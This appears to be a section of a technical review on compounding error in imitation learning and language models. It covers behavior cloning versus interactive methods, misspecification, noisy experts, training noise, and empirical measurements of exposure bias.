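Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound for policies that share parameters. They construct a task with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and a reward of up to one point per step. Any algorithm loses at least a constant times H/n on this task, even if it can query the expert throughout training, and even if a wrong action loses only one point when the expert takes over afterwards.

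A related example in their appendix shows why. An episode starts in one of m states and stays there for all H steps. The expert takes the same action everywhere, except perhaps in one state. A learner that has never seen the expert act in that state may choose wrongly at every step. One demonstration or one query there reveals the right action, so being able to query the expert does not reduce the amount of expert data needed.

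They also analyze DAgger with log loss. When each step has its own rule, DAgger's bound has the recoverability μ where cloning's has the reward range R, and μ can be far smaller. When steps share parameters, DAgger's bound is μHK/n and cloning's is at most HK/n, so DAgger's is better only if μ is well below 1.

These lower bounds rule out an improvement that holds for every class of policies, but querying the expert can still help in particular cases. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first move is random and very complicated, and the second move can repair a bad first one. A learner limited to recordings must master the first move, whereas DAgger can ignore it and learn the repair from a handful of episodes. In another example, the expert follows one of two policies, and a learner can find out which almost at once by deliberately going to a state the expert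 never visits. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that both examples are contrived, but the first shows that practice can help even when the task is too short for errors to compound.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, question how the comparison counts the expert's effort. Foster and colleagues count whole sequences, so labeling all 1,000 states of an episode counts the same as one demonstration. Li and Zhang count individual labels. Their variant of DAgger runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the path it took, and asks the expert to label it. For a deterministic expert, this method has a better guarantee than cloning if a query takes less than about R/μ times as much effort as one recorded step. If R is 1,000 and the expert can undo any mistake while losing 5 points (μ = 5), a query may take up to about 200 times as much effort.

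Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated robots over 1,000 steps. Their method matched or beat cloning on several of the tasks while using half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

### The experiments

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction by training a neural network as the expert, recording n runs of H steps, and training a second network on the recordings with log loss. The second network had the same architecture and fresh random weights, which guaranteed realizability. They repeated this for different values of H and n. They scaled rewards so that the expert averaged at most 1 at every horizon, so a bound without H predicts that regret stays flat as H grows.

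In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure earns reward by walking to the right. The expert was a small network trained by reinforcement learning for 500,000 steps. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game with nine actions, the expert was an existing network that takes only the screen image as input. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, regret stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer recordings helped in BeamRider because they contain more examples of the same skill.

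BeamRider matches the theorem better than Walker2d does because it has a finite set of actions, as text does. Walker2d's actions are real numbers, and a learner that draws them from a bell curve has no chance of reproducing the expert's action exactly, so its ρ is 1 and the deterministic bound is uninformative. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) makes the general point that log loss cannot support the imitation of a deterministic expert with continuous actions. Walker2d's curve may be flat more because the task is stable than because of the theorem.

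In the language test, a model received the beginning of a string made from three kinds of bracket and had to complete it validly in exactly H symbols. The expert was a small GPT-2 with six layers and 96 hidden dimensions, trained from scratch for 40,000 iterations. The learner trained on the expert's completions. The reward was 1 for a valid string and 0 for any other, so its range was fixed. The transformer also shared its parameters across positions.

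Here regret rose with H for a fixed number of demonstrations. In their introduction, Foster and colleagues call performance "largely independent" of H while noting that the results are "more nuanced", but they report the increase plainly in their results section. They attribute it to the difficulty of the task, since longer strings need a more complex policy and so a larger |Π|. As evidence, they multiplied the sizes of the expert's weight matrices, a rough proxy for complexity, and found that the logarithm of this product also grew with H. Both trends also appeared, more weakly, in a car-racing task with obstacles.

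This explanation is consistent with the theorem, but a correlation between two quantities is weak evidence that one causes the other. The test also doesn't show how regret would change with length if the difficulty stayed constant. Length hurt most on the bracket-string task, which is the closest of the four to language modeling, but bracket strings are still far simpler than prose.

The experiments also don't show that log loss caused the flat curves. Earlier studies that favored DAgger used other losses, and Foster and colleagues suggest that this might partly explain why their own results differ. But when they trained with squared error instead of log loss, performance in Walker2d and the car task was about the same. In Walker2d, this may be because the two losses are nearly equivalent for Gaussian policies.

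### What remains of the premise

Sun's argument depends on errors accumulating faster under behavior cloning than under learning with practice. Foster and colleagues show that cloning can match the linear growth Sun attributes only to learners who practice, provided the expert is deterministic, parameters are shared and realizability holds. His inequality "IL > BC" therefore doesn't hold in general, and any claimed advantage of RLHF over SFT needs further support.

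Foster and colleagues apply their result to language models. They expect that when error amplification appears in practice, it comes from a failure to reduce the whole-sequence distance, for reasons such as the architecture, the data or the optimizer. They note that others, including Yann LeCun, have instead speculated that error amplification is a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Shen and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that operate websites, still gives the quadratic worst case as the reason to supervise a student in the states it reaches itself. The worst case is correct for a given ε, but it leaves out what log-loss training can guarantee about whole sequences. The paper also cites Foster and colleagues for "superlinear growth" of the error bound, which is close to the opposite of Foster and colleagues' main result.

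The guarantee still requires a very low error rate. To match a deterministic expert on every token in nine out of ten 10,000-token sequences, a model must average about one error per 100,000 tokens. If the conditions hold, enough demonstrations will achieve this, and the number needed does not depend on sequence length. If the error rate per token instead settles at some fixed value regardless of how much training data is added, the chance of a disagreement grows with length, and the quadratic worst case is possible again.

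## When does compounding error come back?

Even with log-loss training, errors can again grow with sequence length when the model can't reproduce the expert with any parameters, when the demonstrations don't show the behavior we want, or when training stops too far above the lowest possible loss. Practice with an expert available to consult is a proven remedy for some of these failures, but not all.

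### When no setting of the model fits the expert

In a misspecified problem the learner can't match the expert, so it can only aim to come close to the best policy available to it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* measures closeness by D², the squared Hellinger distance from the expert. It proves that log-loss training can produce a policy whose D² is on the order of H times that of the best available policy, even with unlimited data.

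If the best available policy has a D² of 0.001 and responses are 500 tokens long, log-loss training may select a policy with a D² of up to about 0.5, ignoring constants. When each response earns a score between 0 and 1, the learner's average score falls short of the expert's by at most D, so the largest possible shortfall rises from about 0.03 to about 0.7. If every token can earn a point and the expert is deterministic, the bound 4R × D² again allows the shortfall to grow quadratically with H, because R and D² each contribute a factor of H.

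The cause is that log loss, like KL divergence, has no upper limit, and a badly predicted response counts for more the longer it is. For example, suppose the expert gives one fixed answer to each prompt, and training must choose between two models:

- Model A always gives the expert's answer, except on one prompt in a thousand. There it gives each correct token a probability of only 0.1.
- Model B answers that odd prompt perfectly. On every other prompt, a coin flip at the first token decides whether it gives the expert's answer.

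Model A is clearly better, with a D² of 0.002 against 0.59 for model B. Its average log loss is 0.001 × H × log 10, because its loss is log 10 at every token of the odd answers. Model B's average loss is about log 2, or 0.69, at any length. With 100-token answers, model A's loss is 0.23 and training selects it. With 500-token answers, its loss is 1.15, so training selects model B, which is wrong half the time. The switch comes at around 300 tokens, and more data of the same kind doesn't change that.

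### Can a better training method avoid this?

With unlimited computing time, it can. The paper adapts a procedure from statistics, the ρ-estimator, which compares every candidate policy with every rival on whole responses. For each response it takes the ratio x of the two probabilities and converts it into a score,

(√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1)

which always lies between −1 and 1. It then picks the candidate whose worst comparison is the least bad. A hopelessly wrong response can add no more than 1 to a candidate's total, however long it is, so model A beats model B by the same margin at 50,000 tokens as at 500. The D² of the chosen policy stays within a constant factor of the best available. But finding that policy means solving a nested optimization over products of H probabilities, which is impractical for a large network.

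Fast algorithms probably can't do as well. The paper studies a simplified language model in which fixed features of the prefix, combined with adjustable weights, determine the next-token probabilities. This resembles a transformer with every layer frozen except the last. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid a factor that grows roughly like some power of H, though that power might be less than 1, as in √H. With a vocabulary of two tokens, learning the text in blocks of K tokens cuts the factor from H to H/K, but the running time rises steeply with K. The hardness result doesn't apply when the learner has access to the expert's probabilities, as a student model often does when its teacher is another model.

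Replacing log loss with another loss on single tokens doesn't remove the factor of H either. The paper's lower bound applies to any learner that works through the steps in order and sets its rule for each step using only the expert's rules up to that point and its own earlier rules. Even if the learner knows those expert rules perfectly, there is a task on which its D² is, on average, at least a constant times H times the best available. Such a learner must choose its early rules before it knows what the expert does later.

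This result covers next-token training and also some methods that train the learner on states it has reached itself, such as Ross and Bagnell's, which trains a separate policy for each step. Having an expert label every one of those states is therefore not guaranteed to overcome misspecification. It is an open question whether other interactive methods can do better.

The theorem is weaker evidence about practice than it may sound. Its policies share no parameters between steps, whereas a transformer uses the same parameters at every step. The best available D² in the hard task is also 2^−H, so at 50 steps the error the theorem guarantees is on the order of 10⁻¹⁴. The theorem rules out a general guarantee with a factor better than H, but it doesn't show that interactive training fails by a noticeable amount.

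### A learner that sees less than its expert

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) tested imitation with a learner that had less information than the expert. The experts controlled a simulated walker, dog and humanoid, and saw the simulator's full internal state. The learners saw only the three most recent observations, which left out some of the information the experts acted on.

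The team varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and scaled the total reward to lie between 0 and 1, so a constant shortfall across horizons would mean that errors did not compound. Behavior cloning's shortfall rose strongly with the horizon. DAgger's rose too, but less, which Song and colleagues attribute to its ability to recover from mistakes. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks where the learner could match the expert. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause of horizon dependence than having too few demonstrations.

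That conclusion comes from comparing two papers that used different tasks and learners. A stronger test would vary how well the learner can represent the expert and hold everything else fixed. The experiment also used real-valued actions and squared-error loss, so it does not show how next-token training would behave.

Hidden information can also make even the best available policy worse as tasks get longer. Song and colleagues construct a task in which the state changes at random at every step and the learner's sensor is unreliable with probability δ. The gap between the expert and the learner's best possible policy grows in proportion to δH, where H is the task length, until it reaches a constant. When each state follows predictably from the last, earlier readings help the learner work out the current state, and a learner that makes ideal use of its whole history loses only on the order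 of δ at any task length.

A language model conditions on the whole prefix, so misspecification for text is more likely to come from limited capacity than from missing observations. A writer may know things that the prefix doesn't reveal, but a model could still reproduce the frequencies of human text without that information.

### Experts who make mistakes

Misspecification can't explain every reported advantage of practice, because on-policy distillation sometimes beats SFT even when the student has the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle copy it exactly. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* offers another explanation, that the teacher is noisy. In its model, at each step the expert has probability q of taking an action from some noise distribution. The learner trains on this noisy expert, but we judge it against an expert without noise.

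The horizon-free bound would still apply if we only wanted to match the noisy expert, including its slips. Matching the expert without its slips can take about (1−q)^−H times as much recorded data. The paper proves that, in the worst case, every offline method needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with H, even if the learner knows how often the expert slips and what it does when it slips.

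Suppose a slip always leads to a dead end and the decision that matters comes at the last step. Then only recordings with no earlier slip show the expert making that decision. If q is 0.01, about one recording in 152 has no slip in 500 steps, and about one in 537 million has none in 2,000. The table gives the factor for several slip rates.

| Chance of a slip per step | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
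|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 152 | 537 million |

When slips are rare, the factor is roughly e raised to the expected number of slips per response. An average of one slip per response requires nearly three times as much data, which a developer might be able to collect, but an average of twenty makes offline learning infeasible in the worst case.

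A learner that can ask the noisy expert for labels along its own path avoids this explosion. When the expert gives a wrong answer, the learner records a bad label but does not move to a different state, so the mistake doesn't affect the rest of the episode. Correct answers elsewhere can then outweigh the bad label. When the learner knows the noise, the paper gives an algorithm for which the number of practice episodes grows at most as H². For a deterministic expert, it gives another algorithm for which the number of episodes does not depend explicitly on H and the learner does not need to know the noise, as long as the noise is not too frequent or too concentrated on one wrong action.

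The paper's experiments compare offline cloning, standard on-policy distillation and a new variant of it. The student samples its outputs from its own probabilities in the standard version, but in the new variant it always picks its most probable token, as it would in use.

One task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate steps. With an almost perfect expert, most methods succeeded and offline cloning learned fastest. The team then corrupted each of the expert's tokens with probability 0.2 and made every token after the first error random. Offline cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from this expert, even after more than a million interactions, while the new variant reached perfect accuracy.

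The other task was GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 teacher and a 270-million-parameter student. The "clean" expert was the teacher at sampling temperature 1, where it solved 59.89 percent of the test problems. The "noisy" expert was that teacher at temperature 4, where its probabilities were so flattened that it solved none. With the clean expert, all the on-policy methods clearly beat offline cloning. With the noisy expert, only the reverse-KL version of the new variant made progress, while offline cloning and standard on-policy distillation stayed at zero.

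Practice alone was therefore not enough in either noisy test, and how the student generated its practice outputs also mattered. In the addition task, sampling from the student could put an error in the prefix, after which the corrupted expert gave only random answers. Always choosing the most probable token avoids some of these errors.

The noise in both tests was artificial. The addition task made every token after the first slip random, which built in the dead end, whereas people who make a typo usually go on to write a sensible sentence. The other test used a teacher that gets every answer wrong, which no developer would choose. Sampling at temperature 4 doesn't change that teacher's most probable token, so its probabilities contain information that its sampled answers don't show.

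A teacher's accuracy also limits how much harm dead ends can do. If every slip ruined the answer, a teacher could succeed only when it made no slips, so its success rate would be at most (1−q)^H. Dead ends would then multiply the data needed by at most about one divided by that success rate, or 1.7 for a teacher that solves 60 percent of problems. The factor can be enormous only if the teacher is very inaccurate, or if its slips leave the final score intact but still hide what the clean expert would have done. For competent teachers, the exponential result is a weak explanation of why practice helps.

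### Noise from the training process

Training can introduce errors even when the expert is perfect and the model can represent the expert's policy. Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. Because the batches differ, the weights jitter around a good solution. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied how this jitter affects a policy over long runs in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*.

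One experiment tested behavior cloning under nearly ideal conditions. The expert and the simulated two-legged walker were both deterministic, the learner's architecture could represent the expert, and the training set held 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. The cloning loss fell smoothly throughout training, but the total reward swung wildly, even from one update to the next. Supplying fresh demonstrations at every update didn't stop the swings, so a lack of data wasn't the cause.

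Block and colleagues tried 278 changes to the setup. Different architectures and standard regularization didn't stop the swings. Larger batches and a learning rate that shrank quickly did reduce them, but at a high cost in computing time. The most effective remedy was cheap. They kept a running average of the weights, updated after each training step as

average ← (1 − γ) × average + γ × current weights

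where γ is a small number. The random movements partly cancel in the average. This greatly reduced the swings without any new data or practice by the learner.

To explain the swings, Block and colleagues construct a task in which a slightly wrong policy makes each deviation from the expert's path a little larger than the last. If deviations grow by 1 percent per step, they are 145 times larger after 500 steps and about 21,000 times larger after 1,000. The cloning loss can remain small while the lost reward grows exponentially. This is consistent with the quadratic bound because the bound counts disagreements, and a learner with real-valued actions disagrees slightly with the expert at every step.

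Tokens are discrete, so a small change in the weights often leaves the most probable token unchanged. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a small change can switch which one the model picks and so alter the rest of the text. Block and colleagues saw this in 270-million-parameter models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. When checkpoints only a few updates apart continued the same story about a boy, a dog and a ball, in some versions the boy and dog learned to share the ball, and in others the ball fell into a pit.

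These continuations differ, but none is obviously worse. Block and colleagues measured how much the outputs of nearby checkpoints disagreed, partly because there is no agreed reward for a story. The language test shows that small changes in the weights can greatly alter long outputs, but not that mistakes accumulate. Averaging the weights did improve the models' predictions on held-out text. The models are small and date from 2023, and Block and colleagues call this part of their study preliminary.

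### When the learner can represent values but not the policy

A student model too small to copy everything its teacher does may still be able to do the task well, because much of what the teacher does can be arbitrary. The teacher might choose between "start" and "begin" according to complicated habits, even though readers like both equally. A student trained by cloning has to learn those habits, but one trained only to match the teacher's reward could ignore them.

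*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* studies a learner that can represent the expert's value function but perhaps not the expert's policy. It starts from an exact formula for the reward that the learner loses:

loss = sum over steps of the average, over states the learner visits, of Σ [π_expert(a | s) − π_learner(a | s)] × Q(s, a)

The inner sum runs over actions, and Q is the value function that also defines recoverability. If two actions are equally valuable, shifting probability from one to the other does not change the formula's value. A mismatch matters only when it moves probability toward a less valuable action.

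The learner doesn't observe rewards, so it doesn't know Q. The paper's algorithm, OVI, gets around this with a contest at each step:

1. Run the policy learned for the earlier steps, and ask the expert what it would do in the states that result.
2. Among all the value functions the model can represent, find the one under which the learner looks worst compared with the expert.
3. Adjust the learner's policy for this step to reduce that gap, and repeat until no candidate value function shows a large one.
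4. Fix the policy for this step and move on to the next.

The true value function is among the candidates, so the learner's actual loss is at most the worst gap remaining. The number of questions needed grows polynomially with the horizon H, but the polynomial contains the term H⁵/ε⁴, where ε is now the reward we are willing to lose. For 500 steps, one score between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.1, this term alone is about 3 × 10¹⁷. The result shows that efficient learning is possible in theory, but it is little help in estimating how many questions a real system would need.

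The paper proves that in this setting, without stronger assumptions, a learner that has only recordings of the expert needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's policies. A learner that aims only to match the expert's reward may take a different path from the expert, and the recordings don't show what the expert would do on that path.

In the paper's experiments on standard control problems, the expert was a network with layers 64 units wide, and the learners were often narrower. OVI earned more reward than behavior cloning, DAgger and an offline method based on value functions, and its lead was largest when the learner was much smaller than the expert. DAgger's weaker results suggest that querying the expert was not enough and that what the learner tried to match also mattered. The networks were tiny, and each learner trained on only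 ten demonstrations or ten rounds of queries.

### Which conditions hold for language models

Exact realizability almost certainly fails for human text, since no existing model reproduces the full distribution of what people write. We don't know by how much, because nobody can compute the whole-response D² for the best possible parameters of a large model. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* itself questions whether this measure suits language-model pretraining. If the best model's D² is already near 1, multiplying it by H gives an uninformative bound, because D² can't exceed 2.

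Misspecification is more plausible when a small student learns from a much larger teacher, as in the GSM8K experiment. A large model that learns a narrow style of response, or copies a teacher of its own size, may match its expert much more closely. The worst-case factor of H could then multiply a very small error. The theory is therefore most relevant to distillation into small models, where a developer can also query the teacher on the student's outputs.

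Human writers make mistakes too. Developers need to separate those mistakes from what the writers intended if they want better reasoning than the typical training example, but not if they only want text like the training data. Long chains of reasoning also give more chances for mistakes. But writers and good teachers often correct themselves, so the dead-end model is a poor fit. The proven remedy also requires an expert who can answer questions, which a fixed collection of human text can't provide.

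Optimization noise is always present to some degree. Developers commonly lower the learning rate toward the end of training, and in Block and colleagues' control experiments, the swings in quality between checkpoints shrank as the learning rate fell to zero. A developer who sees quality vary between neighboring checkpoints can try averaging their weights before turning to interactive training.

Training a student on its own responses can also cause problems that grow with length. In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the results on noisy experts and value functions explain when interaction helps, but not why on-policy distillation can be fragile. They analyze a student that learns from several teachers, one of which can represent the student's own starting point. Under the reverse KL, the ideal student gives each response a probability proportional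 to a weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities. This mean loses total probability wherever the teachers disagree, and the losses multiply along the response. If the teachers disagree slightly after a correct opening but agree after a wrong one, a long enough response can make the wrong opening more probable than the correct one.

A developer could look for misspecification by training on larger and larger datasets and testing at several output lengths. If the failure rate on long outputs keeps falling toward the expert's as the data grow, the model is behaving as the realizable theory predicts. If it levels off above the expert's rate, and the gap is wider for longer outputs, more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help.

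## What did experiments that measured exposure bias find?

Researchers have tried to measure how much worse particular language models do on their own prefixes than on human ones, because this can't be worked out from theory. Two direct attempts got different results. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found a loss of about 1 or 2 percent that hardly changed over the length of the text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) found that errors grew faster than length and, with some ways of choosing tokens, ended up 60 to 70 percent higher than they would have been without accumulation. Both studies used WikiText-103, a collection of about 100 million words from Wikipedia, and models far smaller than today's.

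### Swapping the prefix

If self-written prefixes do harm, then replacing them with human text should improve what the model writes next. To test this, He and colleagues gave a model the first 20 words of an article and then a prefix of 20 to 100 words. The prefix was either the article's real continuation or one that the model had written. The model then wrote 20 more words, and the team scored only those. Their first measure is a ratio:

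EB-M = score after real prefixes / score after self-written prefixes

A ratio of 1.05 means that the model does 5 percent better after human text than after its own. If errors compound, the ratio should rise with the length of the prefix, because the model has had more chances to make errors in a longer self-written prefix.

The main model was a 16-layer transformer trained on half of the dataset. The other half served as reference text for the scores. When the score was BLEU, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 at every length, which is within the noise. The largest effect was only 1 percent, on backward BLEU, a measure of diversity, where the ratio rose from 1.002 at 20 words to 1.010 at 100. An LSTM, an older type of network, gave similar results, and so did sampling from only the 40 most probable words.

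EB-M ignores whether the new words fit the prefix. A model that picked words by their overall frequency, without looking at the prefix at all, would get a perfect 1. He and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which compares the model's next-word probabilities with the true ones:

EB-C = average gap after self-written prefixes / average gap after real prefixes

Nobody knows the true probabilities for human text, so the team used a model as a stand-in for the human writers. They trained the 16-layer transformer on the full dataset, had it generate a new training set of about the same size, and trained a 4-layer transformer on that. The small model was a poor copy, with a perplexity of 84 on real Wikipedia text against 24 for the large one. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so lower is better. The small model therefore had plenty of errors that could have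 compounded, yet EB-C never exceeded 1.03 and showed no upward trend between 20 and 100 words.

To check that the measures could detect damage, the team also tested real prefixes with their words shuffled. Shuffling raised EB-M with BLEU to between 1.06 and 1.11, and EB-C to about 1.9. The model's own prefixes were evidently much closer to human text than the shuffled ones were.

He and colleagues also let the model keep writing after a damaged prefix and scored a later stretch of its text. The more the model had written between the prefix and the scored stretch, the less damage remained. Even after 120 random words, the transformer produced a recognizable sentence, about a politician who had died of "mild cancer of the left foot". The team calls this self-recovery and suggests that it counteracts exposure bias. Recovery here means a return to ordinary-looking text, so a model could recover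 and still build on a false claim it had made earlier.

Human raters mostly agreed with the automatic scores. Five raters scored each passage from 0 to 5, with 250 passages in each condition. Quality was 0.02 to 0.04 points lower after prefixes the model had written itself, and consistency with the preceding text was 0.11 to 0.13 points lower. Neither gap grew clearly as the prefix went from 20 to 60 words. Part of the consistency gap is unavoidable, since a worse prefix is harder to be consistent with. The quality gaps had error margins of about 0.08, so the experiment could have missed a small trend.

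### Would ordinary training produce strong exposure bias?

An earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, gives a reason to expect only a weak effect. Exposure bias is severe only if a model often writes prefixes after which it predicts poorly. Suppose half of all real strings begin with A and half with B, but the model begins with A 90 percent of the time. Its predictions are perfect after B and off by 0.4 after A. Its average error is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on real prefixes and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 on its own, so EB-C, the ratio of the two, is 1.8.

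He and colleagues think teacher forcing is unlikely to produce such a model. If the model predicts worse after A, it has probably seen A less often in training, so it should also write A less often. This argument is convincing for short strings but weaker for long texts, where nearly every prefix is new and a model can often write improbable prefixes even though each one is rare.

The same version tests ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without teacher forcing. A second network learns to distinguish the generator's output from human text, and the generator learns to produce text that the second network classifies as human. Most of ScratchGAN's EB-C values were below 1, so it predicted better after its own prefixes than after real ones. Its text was still worse than that of ordinary models, as its creators acknowledged. A training method can therefore remove exposure bias without improving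 the text, so evidence that RLHF reduces exposure bias would not by itself explain why people prefer the outputs of models trained with it.

### Adding up the error

Arora and colleagues took their definitions from the theory of imitation learning. They chose an oracle, a model that plays the part of the expert. At each prefix, the error is the KL divergence between the oracle's next-token probabilities and the model's. Let ε(l) be the average error per token over the first l tokens when the oracle supplies the prefixes, and let R(l) be the total error over l tokens when the model writes them. The team calls R(l) the regret and defines two measures:

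AccErr(l) = R(l) / ε(l)

%ExAccErr(l) = 100 × [R(l) − l × ε(l)] / [l × ε(l)]

If self-written prefixes are no harder than the oracle's, the regret R(l) over l tokens equals l × ε(l), where ε(l) is the average error. The accumulated error AccErr, which is R(l) / ε(l), is then l, and the excess is zero. If the average error is 0.1 and the regret over 200 tokens is 30, the accumulated error is 300, and the excess over 200 is 50 percent.

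The experiment tested the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and used a GPT-2 with further training on WikiText-103 as the oracle. The tested model generated texts of up to 512 tokens from 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each. Accumulated error grew faster than text length, and the excess percentage rose almost linearly.

Arora and colleagues describe this growth as near-quadratic. It does have a quadratic component, but at 512 tokens it had less than doubled the total error. By their definitions, accumulated error equals length × (1 + excess), so an excess of 70 percent at 512 tokens gives about 870. The total would be 512 without any accumulation and 512², or about 262,000, in the quadratic worst case.

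The excess depended heavily on decoding, the rule for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while beam search keeps several probable partial texts at each step, five in this case. Plain sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and a temperature above 1 flattens those probabilities before sampling. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

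| Decoding method | Excess error | Share of four-token sequences that are repeats | Distinct tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 90% | 7,833 |
| Beam search | 70% | 81% | 10,966 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 19% | 23,729 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% | 25,225 |
| Top-k (k = 100) | 35% | 17% | 26,251 |
| Top-p (p = 0.94) | 49% | 22% | 22,582 |
| Human text | – | 3% | 28,739 |

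Decoding methods with less excess error also produced less repetitive text with more varied words. In one example, greedy decoding repeated one sentence about a naval blockade, while sampling at temperature 1.2 gave a varied, though invented, story. Arora and colleagues reason that the decoding method doesn't affect ε, which depends only on the model and the oracle's text, so the better text probably comes from less accumulation of error.

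This inference is weak because decoding affects repetition directly. Once a sentence has appeared twice, another copy can become the most probable continuation, and greedy decoding then keeps repeating it. Excess error also doesn't perfectly predict which decoding method repeats more, since beam search had more excess error than greedy decoding but repeated itself less. Finally, a greedy decoder puts all its probability on one token, so it follows a different policy from the one whose error ε measures. Some of its 61 percent may therefore come from the decoding rule and not from teacher forcing.

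### What perplexity leaves out

Developers usually compute perplexity on human text, so it measures the model's error on human prefixes. Arora and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9997 between log perplexity and the average error ε, which is almost guaranteed because the two differ by a constant. Log perplexity's correlation with regret per token was only 0.40.

GPT-2 had a respectable perplexity of 37.5 on WikiText-103 without having trained on it, but it still fell into loops under greedy decoding. However, the correlations between perplexity and accumulated error compare different text lengths, so they don't show whether a model with lower perplexity also accumulates less error, which a developer choosing between models would want to know.

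### Why the two studies disagree

EB-C and Arora and colleagues' excess error are similar measures. Both compare a model's average distance from a reference on text the model wrote with its average distance on the reference's text. Under plain sampling, which both teams used, Arora and colleagues found an excess of 39 percent, equivalent to a ratio of 1.39, while He and colleagues found ratios of 1.00 to 1.03.

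Text length accounts for part of the difference. He and colleagues used prefixes of at most 100 words, while the texts in the other study were up to 512 tokens long. If the excess under plain sampling grows in proportion to length and reaches 39 percent at 512 tokens, it would be about 8 percent at 100. That is much closer to He and colleagues' result but still several times larger.

The measures of distance also differ. He et al. used total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which are bounded, unlike KL divergence. A few very bad predictions could therefore raise the KL total a lot while hardly changing EB-C. Which measure is more informative depends on whether those rare predictions spoil the text.

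The choice of reference may matter even more. The small model that He and colleagues tested had trained on text from its reference, so "real" prefixes resembled its training data. The oracle had trained on WikiText-103 but GPT-2 had not, so the comparison mixes exposure bias with the difference between Wikipedia and the text that GPT-2 learned from. The oracle may also be unreliable on strange prefixes, because training on encyclopedia articles doesn't teach a network how to continue correctly after the same sentence has appeared ten times.

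The studies also define errors differently. Any good continuation counts as correct under EB-M and the human ratings, even if it takes the article in a new direction. Arora and colleagues count every departure from the oracle's probabilities as an error, whether or not a reader would mind. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference in findings, since both teams used small networks.

Both experiments used open-ended text. He and colleagues warn that their prefix swap can mislead in dialogue or translation if the model's output is scored against the original reference. Suppose someone asks, "What did you do yesterday?" The reference answer is "I watched a movie", and the model would have said "I went to school". Given "I watched", the model can more easily guess the rest of the reference. Given "I went", it can complete a good answer and still get a low overlap score. The swap would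 then seem to reveal exposure bias even if the model had none. A fair test needs a reference answer that continues the model's own opening.

### Generalization, translation and drift

Florian Schmidt argued in 2019 that the underlying problem is generalization, since nearly every long prefix a model is given in use is new to it, whether a person or the model wrote it. On this view, who wrote the prefix matters less than how far it departs from what the model can handle. The results of Tianxing He and colleagues fit this reading, since prefixes written by the model did little harm and shuffled ones did a lot. But as they point out, Schmidt did not offer a way to measure exposure bias, so his account is hard to test against theirs.

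If Schmidt is right, exposure bias should do more harm when the input is already unfamiliar. Chaojun Wang and Rico Sennrich reported such a case in machine translation in 2020. They linked exposure bias to hallucinations, which are fluent translations that have little to do with the source sentence. They found the problem under domain shift, where the test text differs in kind from the training text. Training on the system's own translations reduced these hallucinations. A test on familiar text, such as a Wikipedia model continuing Wikipedia articles, could miss this harm. Arora and colleagues object that neither Schmidt nor Wang and Sennrich directly tied the generalization gap to exposure bias.

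Also in 2020, Braverman and colleagues measured the entropy rate of generated text, which is the average uncertainty per token. It rose as models wrote, so the text became less predictable the longer it ran. Long generated text can therefore differ statistically from human text even when a model predicts human text well. The rise doesn't establish that the model makes more and more mistakes, because small biases in its probabilities could also cause it. Greedy decoding's loops have the opposite effect and make text more predictable. "Degeneration over length" therefore covers at least two different problems, and a remedy for one could make the other worse.

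### Measurements from 2026

More recent measurements come mainly from distillation, where the teacher model serves as the reference. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied Arora and colleagues' excess-error measure to small models that answer questions about images. The students used language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the teachers had 7 or 8 billion. The team held out 1,000 examples with responses longer than 100 tokens and compared student and teacher on text written by each.

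For students trained by SFT or standard distillation, the excess rose quickly and then leveled off at around 30 percent. From that point, total error grows in proportion to length. Continuing from prefixes they had written themselves therefore increased the students' error, but the error did not compound quadratically.

Chen and colleagues also plot the accumulated error on self-written text and on training text, and point to the widening gap between the two. A widening gap is not enough to show compounding. If a student's error stays at 0.10 per token on training text and 0.13 on its own text, the totals are 10 and 13 after 100 tokens and 20 and 26 after 200. The gap grows from 3 to 6 only because the text is twice as long.

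Their remedy trains the student on prefixes that include a little of its own text. At each position in a training response, the student proposes four possible next tokens, and training matches its prediction after each of them to the teacher's. The excess then stayed between −10 and 10 percent. The negative values mean the student was closer to the teacher on its own text than on the teacher's. They also show that, in practice, regret can fall below l × ε(l), which Arora and colleagues treat as its lower bound.

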